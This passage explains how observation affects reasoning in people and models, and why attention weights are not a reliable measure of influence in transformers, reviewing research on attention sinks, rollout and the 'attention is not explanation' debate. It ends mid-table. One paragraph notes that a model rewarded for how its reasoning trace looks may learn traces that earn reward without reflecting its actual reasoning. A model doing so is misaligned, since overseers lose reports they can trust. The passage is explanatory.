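Even when people did not need a mouse, hiding the numbers made each look about 75% longer and made people go back less often. Using the mouse slowed the whole decision, while the two groups who used only their eyes took similar amounts of time. Someone who treats the length of a look as a measure of thought would conclude that the mouse group thought about each number twice as hard as the group who could see everything, although the gambles were the same.

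The order of search changed less, with very similar proportions of moves between each pair of numbers in all three groups. The method had no significant overall effect on choices, although for two of the five kinds of gamble, students who uncovered numbers by looking took the riskier option more often than those who used a mouse (59% against 39%, and 37% against 21%). Franco-Watkins and Johnson had not predicted these differences, and with five kinds of gamble and three pairs of groups, there were fifteen comparisons in which such a difference could have arisen by chance. The differences are weak evidence that the method changes choices, but the study was too small to rule out an effect.

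### Thinking aloud

In a think-aloud study, people say what is going through their minds as they work. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in the 1980s that speaking need not disturb the thinking, as long as people only voice thoughts that are already in words in their short-term memory. On their account, speaking does disturb the thinking when people have to put images into words, explain themselves, or talk while holding a lot in mind.

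Russo and colleagues tested this theory with 24 students and four tasks. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three three-digit numbers in their heads. The theory allowed for that, since talking competes with remembering the running total. But thinking aloud also raised accuracy by 20 points when students picked the gamble with the higher average payoff, a task where the theory predicted no change. Thinking aloud had no significant effect on accuracy in anagrams or a visual pattern puzzle. Averaged over the four tasks, the effect on accuracy was not significant, because the gain and the loss largely cancelled out. For each task, only six students thought aloud and six others worked in silence, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

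A much larger body of evidence favours Ericsson and Simon. According to Double and Birney, a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best found that simply voicing one's thoughts did not affect performance, while requests for additional information, such as explanations, improved it. But an average across many tasks can hide opposite effects, as it did in Russo and colleagues' experiment. Double and Birney also mention an exception in which older adults who thought aloud during a test of visual reasoning gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points, even though nobody asked them to explain anything. Younger adults showed no such gain.

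*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest single experiment so far. Participants played the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers into 24 using basic arithmetic. The researchers assigned 640 people to think aloud and 60 to work without that instruction. On the same problems, the people thinking aloud were right 49% of the time and the other group 53%. This gap is not statistically significant by the usual standard. If thinking aloud had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.067). The people thinking aloud were also slower, by a statistically significant margin, taking 125.1 seconds per problem compared with 117.7 (p = 0.008).

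This does not establish that thinking aloud has no effect on accuracy. The silent group was small, so the experiment could have missed a real difference of a few points. Wurgaft and colleagues also discarded 1,240 of the 6,400 think-aloud trials because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the problem. They could not filter the silent group the same way, and people who stop talking may be unusually stuck or unusually absorbed. If the gap is real, the slowness of thinking aloud might fully explain it, because each problem had a three-minute limit.

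Wurgaft and colleagues also checked whether thinking aloud changed which problems people found hard, since a new way of reasoning might make some problems easier and others harder. Accuracy on individual problems correlated at 0.79 between people who thought aloud and those who didn't, close to the 0.83 between random halves of the think-aloud group. This is some evidence that both groups reasoned similarly, though the same problems can be hard for people using different methods.

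People's own accounts suggest that the effects of thinking aloud vary a lot from person to person, which averages can hide. In *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, Choi and Arguello (2026) asked 44 people how thinking aloud affected them while they researched gut health online. The participants described 21 effects, 14 helpful and 7 harmful. Some of these were contradictory. For example, talking helped some people concentrate but distracted others. A few felt self-conscious, including one who took the research more seriously to avoid sounding stupid. The study had no silent group, so these are impressions rather than measured effects.

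Researchers could avoid disturbing a decision by asking about it afterwards, but people then have to rely on memory. Russo and colleagues found substantial forgetting or invention in such reports on all four tasks. In the Swiss phone study's first experiment, students described their strategies after making all their choices, in enough detail for a program to apply them. The strategies predicted 73% of the choices, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But in two thirds of trials, students kept looking up details of a phone after their stated strategy had ruled it out. Either the descriptions left something out or people look up more than their strategy needs.

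Recording gaze and speech together lets researchers check each against the other, but one recording method may disturb the other. Benz, Taha and Vorholzer (2026), in *Data evaluation processes of different-sized datasets*, had 20 physics students interpret two graphs, one while thinking aloud and one in silence. The students looked at similar parts of the graphs in both conditions, but Benz and colleagues caution that the sample is too small to show that talking made no difference.

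Even asking people to rate their confidence can change how well they reason. Double and Birney found that students who rated their confidence after each item of a reasoning test did better than students who gave no ratings. Among older adults, the ratings helped people who were confident in their reasoning and hurt people who were not. Later experiments traced much of this to the word "confident", which seems to remind people of what they already believe about their own ability. Replacing it with "likely" weakened the effect.

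### Recording a model

Asking a person to open boxes or talk may change how they reason, but saving a model's attention weights does not, in principle, change its computation. The model computes the weights anyway, so copying them to a file does not affect the forward pass, the calculation that turns a text into probabilities for the next token. Recording therefore differs from an intervention, which alters the computation on purpose. An experimenter can check that recording has no effect by running the same model on the same text with and without it and comparing the outputs. This test is harder to do with a person, who would remember the first attempt.

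Recording attention weights often requires different software, because FlashAttention does not return them. It computes the weights in small blocks, adds each block's contribution to a running total and discards the block. To record the weights, an auditor can use ordinary attention, either in the original run or in a second run over the saved text.

FlashAttention and ordinary attention calculate the same formula, but they do the arithmetic in a different order, so rounding can make their results differ slightly. This rarely affects any single token, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the program picks, and the model then continues from different text. Running the model again over saved text avoids this problem because the tokens are already fixed. The attention weights then come from the second run, so a careful auditor would check that both runs gave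 the tokens nearly the same probabilities.

Some recordings come from models that differ even more from those in everyday use. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) recorded attention in three small open models, using ordinary attention and rounding each learned parameter to 4 bits to save memory. The recorded attention weights therefore describe the rounded models. The full-precision versions may well behave similarly, but that needs checking.

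Observing a model can change its reasoning, as it can a person's, when the observer asks it to reason differently. Asking for written reasoning can affect a model far more than a person. Basu and Chakraborty found that Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of school mathematics problems when told to answer directly and 96% when told to work step by step. A person can still think silently, but a model that has to answer at once has no written steps to build on. For a model that relies on those steps, the chain of thought is part of the reasoning process as well as a record of it.

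The wording of the prompt matters too. Basu and Chakraborty had DeepSeek-V3.2 reason in writing about whether each of 100 film reviews was positive or negative. They then removed one sentence of the reasoning at a time and asked for the answer again. Under their original prompt, 11.9% of these removals changed the answer, a share they call "step necessity". It rose to 20.6% when they told the model to "Break down the key sentiment indicators one by one", but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

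With the new prompt, the model got 24 reviews wrong instead of 5, so the prompt had changed the process as well as the record. Someone who looked only at step necessity could miss that change and conclude that the model was relying more on its reasoning, and that the reasoning was therefore a better guide to the answer. The errors might help explain the higher necessity. If the new reasoning left the model less sure of its answer, removing any one sentence could more easily change that answer.

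Another prompt asked the model to explain why each step was necessary. The model wrote 17.6 steps per review, compared with 12.3, but its answers did not depend on them much more. Step necessity was 15.4%, against 14.1% for the standard prompt in the same test. The standard prompt's result ranged from 10.8% to 14.1% across Basu and Chakraborty's tests, so the 1.3-point difference means little, while the other prompt's 8.7-point difference is harder to dismiss.

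If an auditor adds an instruction to make a model's reasoning easier to follow, the findings may not apply to the model without that instruction. Training can have a more lasting effect. If developers reward a model for how its trace looks, it may learn to produce traces that earn the reward, whether or not they reflect how it reaches its answers.

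## Why is an attention weight not the same as influence?

Suppose an auditor saves the attention weights from the potassium case without disturbing the run, and they correctly show that one head gave 0.62 of its weight to the potassium value. Given how attention works, it does not follow that the value supplied 62% of what the head contributed, let alone 62% of the reason for the answer.

### From scores to output

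Three formulas express what a head does. The first scores each position j as a source of information for position i:

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d

Here q_i is the query at position i, k_j is the key at position j, and d is the number of entries in each. The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The standard function that turns the scores into weights is called softmax:

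weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_m exp(score(i, m))

The sum covers every position m that the head can draw on. The head then computes its output:

output(i) = Σ_j weight(i, j) × f(x_j)

In this formula, x_j is the running vector at position j. The function f combines the two transformations the head applies to x_j, one to make the value vector and one to write the result.

In the potassium case, scores of 2.0 for the potassium value, 0.9 for the drug's name and 0.7 for everything else (treated here as one position) would give the earlier weights. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.46 and 2.01, which add up to 11.86. Dividing each exponential by this total gives 0.62, 0.21 and 0.17.

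Because the weights must sum to 1, each depends on all the scores. If the score for the drug's name rose to 3.0, the weight on the potassium value would fall to 0.25, even though its own score had not changed. A weight may therefore be lower in one record than in another only because other tokens scored higher.

### The size of what a head copies

Each term of a head's output is an attention weight multiplied by a transformed vector f(x_j), so its size depends on the vector's length as well as the weight. If a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a vector of length 0.1 and a weight of 0.2 to a vector of length 2, the contributions have lengths of 0.08 and 0.4. The second position contributes five times as much as the first, with a quarter of the weight.

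In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured both the attention weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply in BERT, Google's 2018 language model, using 992 Wikipedia extracts. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put very large weights on a marker that separates passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the larger the weight on this marker, the shorter its vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out and the marker contributed little. For ordinary words, there was almost no such relationship (−0.06).

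BERT also reduces the contribution of common words in a way that the attention weights don't show. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). In a system that translated German into English, Kobayashi and colleagues matched words to their translations more accurately when they multiplied each weight by the length of the transformed vector than when they used the weights alone.

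Multiplying an attention weight by the vector's length still doesn't measure influence on the answer, because it ignores direction. Two contributions of length 0.4 that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector may point in a direction that no later layer responds to.

### Different weights, same output

Suppose an attention head draws on three positions whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) leave out the middle position and the weights (0, 1, 0) use only that position, but both give an output of 2, so the rest of the model receives the same number. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) also both give 2.

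Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that alternatives like these generally exist when a text is long enough. A head assigns n weights to a text of n tokens. Keeping the output the same imposes one condition for each of the d entries in the value vector, and keeping the sum of the weights at 1 imposes one more. This leaves at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. In the example, the one independent way is to lower both outer weights by the same amount and raise the middle weight by twice as much. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 ways. The weights can change less when one position already has nearly all the weight, because no weight can fall below zero.

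Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. In BERT, effective and ordinary weights are identical for texts of up to 64 tokens and become less similar as texts get longer. With effective attention, the large weights on the separating marker in the middle layers disappear, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths. But effective weights can be negative, so they are no longer shares of a whole. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different correction that makes the weights unique and keeps them as shares.

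*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof considers how a head uses its weights but not how it produces them. The weights come from queries and keys, and the size of the keys limits which patterns a head can produce. A real head may therefore be unable to produce some of the alternatives that the proof allows.

The auditor's record is still an accurate account of the weights the head used, but the proof shows that different weights could have produced the same output. Other researchers have replaced the weights in trained models to find out how much this matters in practice.

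### Mixing across layers

A heat map labels each column with a token, but a head gathers information from the running vector at that token's position. After the first layer, this vector also contains information from other positions. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much each input token contributed to each vector in BERT by calculating how sensitive the vector was to small changes in the token. The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last.

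The labels still carry information, however. Even in the last two layers, a position's own token was the largest single contributor to its vector about 70% of the time, and a simple learned transformation could recover 93% of the original tokens from the final vectors. The vector at "6.8" probably still identifies that token, but much of its content came from other tokens.

Mixing can mislead an auditor. Suppose a model has two layers and three positions: the potassium value "6.8", the full stop after it, and the last position before the answer. In the first layer, the full stop gives a weight of 0.8 to "6.8" and 0.2 to itself, while the last position gives 0.1 to each of the others and 0.8 to itself. In the second layer, the last position gives 0.1 to "6.8", 0.7 to the full stop and 0.2 to itself. A heat map of the second layer would highlight the full stop, although that position may be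 carrying information from "6.8".

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace attention weights back to the input. Both average the heads in each layer, then halve every weight and add 0.5 to the weight each position gives itself. The added 0.5 represents the running vector that the position carries forward.

Their first method, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along a connection. It multiplies the weights along every path and adds up the paths. In the example, "6.8" reaches the last position in three ways:

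- It stays in place in the first layer and moves in the second: 1 × 0.05 = 0.05.
- It moves to the full stop and then to the last position: 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14.
- It moves in the first layer and stays in place in the second: 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03.

The total is 0.22. The other method, attention flow, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe, so a path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. The same three paths carry 0.05, 0.35 and 0.05, a total of 0.45.

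| | "6.8" | Full stop | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the second layer | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Attention rollout | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The flow figures do not sum to 1 because the method calculates each one separately. Rollout scores the full stop slightly higher than "6.8" and flow scores it slightly lower, although both start from the same weights. Both methods treat every head as equally important, give a layer's attention the same weight as the vector it adds to, and ignore the feed-forward blocks and the lengths of the value vectors.

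Abnar and Zuidema tested raw attention weights, attention rollout and attention flow on a small transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the prediction changed. In the final layer, the raw weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

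The improvement was much smaller in a model that classified the sentiment of sentences. Abnar and Zuidema compared the weights with the output's sensitivity to small changes in each word, and found correlations of 0.09 for ordinary weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The verb model had scored 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61 on the same measure. They also warn that both methods favour early tokens in models that generate text from left to right, as most language models do. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout, but specifies that "influence" means what rollout calculates, not how the model's internal vectors change.

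### Attention sinks

Researchers say that a head *attends to* a position when it gives that position a large weight. In many language models, heads attend mostly to the first token, whatever it is, and researchers call such a position an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that in a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, went to a marker that opens the text. The marker received an average weight of at least 0.8 in 78% of that model's heads, compared with 46% in the smallest model of the same family.

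Attention sinks develop partly because softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add at some position still has to put its weight somewhere. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has much shorter value vectors than other tokens, so attending to it changes little. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that a head's output can be no longer than the weighted sum of the lengths of its value vectors. If a head gives 0.95 of its weight to a sink whose value vector has length 0.02, and 0.05 to other tokens whose value vectors have length 1, its output has length at most 0.069.

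Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token when it is an apostrophe and copies its long value vector. Otherwise, the head attends to the opening marker, which has the shortest value vector, and adds almost nothing.

With softmax attention, some tasks require a sink. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, studied a task in which a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token and zero everywhere else. To output zero, a head has to put its weight on a token whose value is close to zero. The first token can have such a value because it has no content to preserve, whereas the head needs the content of ordinary tokens when the trigger appears. Ran-Milo proved that a model with a single softmax layer can solve this task accurately only by giving nearly all its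 weight to the first token at almost every other position. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, can solve it with no weight on the first token.

Deleting the sink from the record and rescaling the remaining weights can also mislead an auditor. If a head gives 0.95 of its attention to the sink, 0.04 to the potassium value and 0.01 to everything else, rescaling raises the potassium value's share to 80%. The head would then seem to depend heavily on potassium when it was almost inactive.

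A sink can be important even though its content contributes almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through Gemma 7B's internal vectors when they removed the opening marker. They argue that sinks keep the vectors distinct by limiting how much positions mix. In small models trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56, because these models depend heavily on having somewhere to put the attention weight.

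Other sinks pass on information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in models that process images. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting these vectors to zero made little difference. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same information to every position that attended to them. Removing that information changed the model's final vectors. Both kinds appear as the same bright stripe on a heat map of attention weights, so telling them apart requires looking at the value vectors too.

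Sinks in language models can also pass on information. According to *Attention Sinks* (2025), tokens in Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium that attended to the same sink received a similar "tag", which still grouped them in deeper layers.

Some newer designs largely remove sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate that multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, so the output can be cut to almost nothing without a sink. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. But the gate is another factor between weight and influence. If a head gives the potassium value a weight of 0.62 and the head's gate is 0.05, the value contributes only as much as it would with a weight of 0.031 and no gate.

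### Computation without attention

The trace also leaves out what the feed-forward blocks compute. Suppose the head passes on the potassium level, and one unit in the feed-forward block outputs the amount by which the level exceeds 5, or zero if it does not. Changing the recorded level from 4.2 to 4.8 leaves the unit's output at 0, but changing it to 6.8 raises the output to 1.8. The head's weight could be 0.62 in all three cases. The trace would then show that the head passed on the number, but not that the model compared it with the normal range, which is the step a procedure claim is about.

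Feed-forward blocks also affect where later heads attend. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) attributes attention sinks to a few early feed-forward blocks, which give certain tokens extremely large internal values. A later step rescales these tokens' vectors, making them almost identical, and many heads have queries that match the resulting keys. The weights on a sink therefore depend partly on computation that does not appear in the attention trace.

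### What a weight of zero rules out

A weight of exactly zero supports a firmer conclusion than a large weight does, because it means the position contributed nothing directly through that head, whatever its vector contained. Softmax weights are always positive in theory, so exact zeros come from the mask that hides later positions, the rounding of tiny numbers, or other designs such as ReLU attention.

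Even if one head gives a token a weight of zero, the token's information may still arrive through another head or through a third position. In the two-layer example, the last position could give "6.8" a weight of zero in both layers and still receive the potassium value through the full stop.

To rule out any influence, an auditor has to consider every path through every head and layer, including the running vectors that positions carry forward. Barbero and colleagues derived a limit on how sensitive a position's final vector can be to an input token. To calculate it, they multiply the weights along each path, add up the products for all paths, and multiply the sum by a constant. If every path contains a zero weight, the limit is zero.

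The attention mask prevents a token from influencing the tokens before it, so some influences can be ruled out without an experiment. If a model writes that the patient should not take the drug, and the laboratory result enters the text only afterwards, the model had no access to the result when it wrote the statement and cannot have used it.

A zero attention weight is less conclusive evidence that a token had no influence when the weight depends on the text. Barbero and colleagues' limit treats the weights as fixed, but changing a token can also change the weights. For example, a ReLU head might attend only to abnormal results. At a potassium level of 4.2, its weight is zero and the model approves the drug. At 6.8, its weight is positive and the model refuses. The approval depended on the potassium level even though the head copied nothing from it, because the normal level made the weight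 zero. A mask avoids this problem because its zeros do not depend on the tokens.

### Why a head attends where it does

Even a complete record of weights and values does not explain why a head attended to the potassium value. Researchers have recently tried to explain this using *features*, which are directions in the running vector that tend to be active when a particular concept is present, such as a country or a person's name. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features from a large collection.

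A score is the product of a query and a key, so if each is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair of features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes this as:

score = Σ_a Σ_b z_a × z_b × s_ab + bias terms

Here z_a is the activity of feature a at the position that gathers information, and z_b is the activity of feature b at the position that supplies it. The head's learned parameters determine s_ab, the strength of attraction between the two features. If the activities are 2 and 3 and s_ab is 0.25, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.25 = 1.5 to the score.

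Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied this method to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They asked it a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The heads that selected option B were responding to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of that option. To test this, the researchers weakened the feature there and added it to one of the wrong options, and the model's answer shifted as expected.

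In another test, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the procedure they had expected, in which the model recalls the colour of bananas and then compares it with the colour in the question. Instead, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries reversed their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". This is evidence about the model's procedure as well as the information it used, and it came from examining features and intervening on them, not from the attention weights alone.

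Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to the link between a feature in one layer and a feature in the next. They multiply the attention weight by the activity of both features and by how far the copied content points towards the later feature. This accounts for size and direction, which the weight leaves out. However, their method explains the scores but not the competition between positions that turns scores into weights. The autoencoder also misses part of each vector, and in the multiple-choice example this hid how the model had worked out which answer was correct.

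Feature attribution can help explain attention weights that look arbitrary. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined a head in the same model. The head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "a real laugh". The pair of features that added most to the attention score was one for Ivory Coast and one for Zambia. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they used 51 other African countries instead, the median weight was 0.27, so the contrast between two countries seems to explain only part of the original weight.

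A related method, from Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, divides the space of queries and keys into a small number of interpretable components. Another, from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), uses extra training to make attention sparse, then traces which features make the remaining heads connect two positions.

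Explaining individual weights does not necessarily reveal the rule a head follows. Luger and colleagues studied a head that helps process years, which the model splits into two tokens, such as "1" and "776". In each example, the head attended from the last three digits to the "1", and the features matched that description. When the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, although the examples had suggested it would do so for every year from 1000 to 1999.

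## What did the dispute over attention as explanation settle?

By 2019, researchers often published heat maps of attention weights next to a model's predictions, as if the highlighted words were the reasons for those predictions. Three papers that year tested this idea, mostly on small recurrent classifiers rather than the large transformers now in use. They showed that in those classifiers, a word's attention weight is a poor guide to how much the word affected the output. The dispute left open whether attention can ever explain a prediction, partly because the two sides wanted different things from an explanation.

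The best-known experiments used a BiLSTM, which consists of two recurrent networks that process a text one word at a time, one forwards and the other backwards. Each network passes a vector from one word to the next, and the BiLSTM joins the two vectors at each word into a *hidden state*. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and adds up the weighted states, and a simple classifier turns the sum into a prediction. Each word has only one weight, so a heat map needs no averaging over heads or layers. But each hidden state can contain information from anywhere in the text.

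### Jain and Wallace's two tests

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained BiLSTMs to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

Jain and Wallace compared how attention ranked the words in an input with the rankings from two other measures of importance. The gradient is how fast the output changes as a word's input changes very slightly. Leave-one-out is how much the output changes when the experimenter deletes the word. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they disagree on as many pairs as they agree on.

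| | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, no recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records (acute anaemia) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient agree on the order of just over two thirds of word pairs, when guessing would give half. The last column comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its weights agreed with the gradient much better, so Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network caused the weaker agreement. In a BiLSTM, each attention weight applies to a hidden state that many words have influenced, but the heat map displays it under one word.

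These figures could also be low because most words in a long text hardly matter. If their tiny weights fall in an arbitrary order, τ will be low even when attention picks out the few important words. Jain and Wallace replied that this noise should also weaken the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Yet on every dataset but one, those two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with leave-one-out, by more than 0.2 on average. They conceded that attention might still identify the few most important words correctly.

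In the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but moved the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. One film review included the phrase "what a waste of time". The BiLSTM put a large weight on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They found weights that favoured "was" and produced the same probability, and shuffling typically changed the output by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction.

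The search found very different weights for many texts in most datasets. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in those records are strong evidence of the diagnosis, and moving weight away from them did change the prediction.

In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) offered an explanation for these results. In this kind of model, the score that determines the prediction is a weighted average of the scores that each hidden state would produce alone. Suppose a review has three hidden states, with scores of −4.5, −4.6 and −4.7. Whatever the attention weights, the average lies between −4.7 and −4.5, so the predicted probability that the review is positive stays between 0.009 and 0.011. Tutek and Šnajder found a similar pattern in trained models. When a BiLSTM classified news articles, a single hidden state gave the predicted class an average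 probability of 0.887. Most hidden states already encoded the predicted class, so it made little difference which ones the attention layer weighted most.

Jain and Wallace's conclusion about "waste" and "was" therefore needs a qualification. The hidden state at "was" may be negative because the backward network carried information there from "waste". In that case the prediction depends on "waste" under both sets of weights, and only the position where the attention layer picks up its effect has changed. The second test is good evidence that the prediction did not depend much on the weights, but weaker evidence about which words the model used.

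### Removing what the model attends to

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) set an easier test for attention. The weights only had to rank the hidden states correctly, regardless of which words had influenced those states. Serrano and Smith trained classifiers to sort Yahoo questions by topic and to predict the ratings in IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews. They then set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classification changed.

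Some of these models gave weights to whole sentences. Serrano and Smith removed the sentence with the largest weight and, separately, another chosen at random. When only one removal changed the classification, it was usually that of the sentence with the largest weight. But in 84 to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the classification.

A sentence can contribute to a classification even if removing it changes nothing. For example, a question about sport may mention the game in several sentences, any of which is enough to identify the topic. Serrano and Smith therefore removed items in order of attention weight, largest first, until the classification changed. If the ranking is good, this should take few removals. They compared the attention order with a random order and with one based on gradients, which measured how sensitive the decision was to each weight.

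Removing words in order of attention often changed the prediction sooner than removing them in random order, but later than removing them in gradient order. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order was faster in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order. Some models kept their original classification until most of the words had been removed. Explaining such a prediction by the few words with the most attention would have been wrong, because the model could reach the same answer without them.

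Classifications changed after far fewer removals when the model did less mixing before the attention layer. Serrano and Smith saw a drop when they replaced the recurrent network with one that mixes only neighbouring words, and a much larger one when they left out that stage. Without it, attention also ranked the words about as well as the gradients did, or better, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for their simpler model. An attention weight is therefore a better guide to what the model uses when little mixing happens first. This is discouraging for transformers, where dozens of layers may mix information before a given attention layer.

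Even if attention ranked words correctly by importance, it would not show whether each word supported or opposed the prediction. Attention weights are never negative, so a large one may belong to a word that counted against the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model became less confident, as it should if that input had supported the prediction. Confidence instead rose in 28% of cases for news articles, 31% for Yelp reviews and 40% for questions about images. One Yelp review, which the model classified as negative, praised "good service" but complained of "horrible garbage". A heat map that highlights both phrases cannot show that one supported the negative classification and the other opposed it.

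Liu and colleagues reduced these errors to between 2 and 6% by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient. But the improved score is no longer an attention trace. An auditor who had saved only the attention weights could not calculate it, because the gradient depends on the rest of the model.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace had instead searched for weights separately for each text and inserted them by hand, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A typical film review in their data has 179 words, so a search has a lot of freedom to find weights that happen to give the right total.

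This is a good objection to treating the alternative weights as equally accurate accounts of what the model did. The model put its weight on "waste", not "was", and the trace records that correctly. But a use claim also requires the output to depend on what the trace records, and changing only the weights is a reasonable way to test that.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing *the* explanation. A prediction may have several good explanations, so finding a second one does not make the first false. This holds for a modest use claim. If a patient has both high potassium and severe kidney disease, the potassium can have contributed to the model's answer even though the kidney disease would have been enough. But the possibility of several explanations does not show that any given heat map is one of them, and it does not help support a procedure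 claim.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's most practical contribution was a set of baselines. They retrained each classifier with every attention weight fixed at the same value, so that the model averaged its hidden states, and compared F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles and from 0.942 to 0.934 on newsgroup posts. The largest drop was on the diabetes records, from 0.775 to 0.706. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the news and newsgroup data from their later tests. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) also warned that results from text classification, where learned attention barely improves performance, might not carry over to tasks such as translation.

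The uniform-weights baseline shows whether a task requires learned attention, but a particular model might rely on its attention weights even if it could have learned to do the task without them. The baseline is most useful to an auditor as a warning, because if uniform weights work just as well, there is little reason to expect the learned weights to reveal how the model does the task.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight copies of each classifier from different random starting points. The attention weights varied a lot between these ordinary copies for records of patients without diabetes, so it was less remarkable that Jain and Wallace had found very different weights. But the weights were surprisingly stable for short sentences from film reviews.

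To meet their own objection, they then trained a whole second model to match the first one's predictions while attending differently, instead of inserting weights by hand. This worked on all four remaining datasets. On full film reviews, the second model scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, and the two models' attention weights differed by an average of 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. Two trained models could therefore reach nearly the same outputs with quite different attention, although the weights generally could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's search without changing the predictions.

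Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the alternative weights were equally meaningful by using them to guide a simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. The table gives this network's F1 scores with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
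| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
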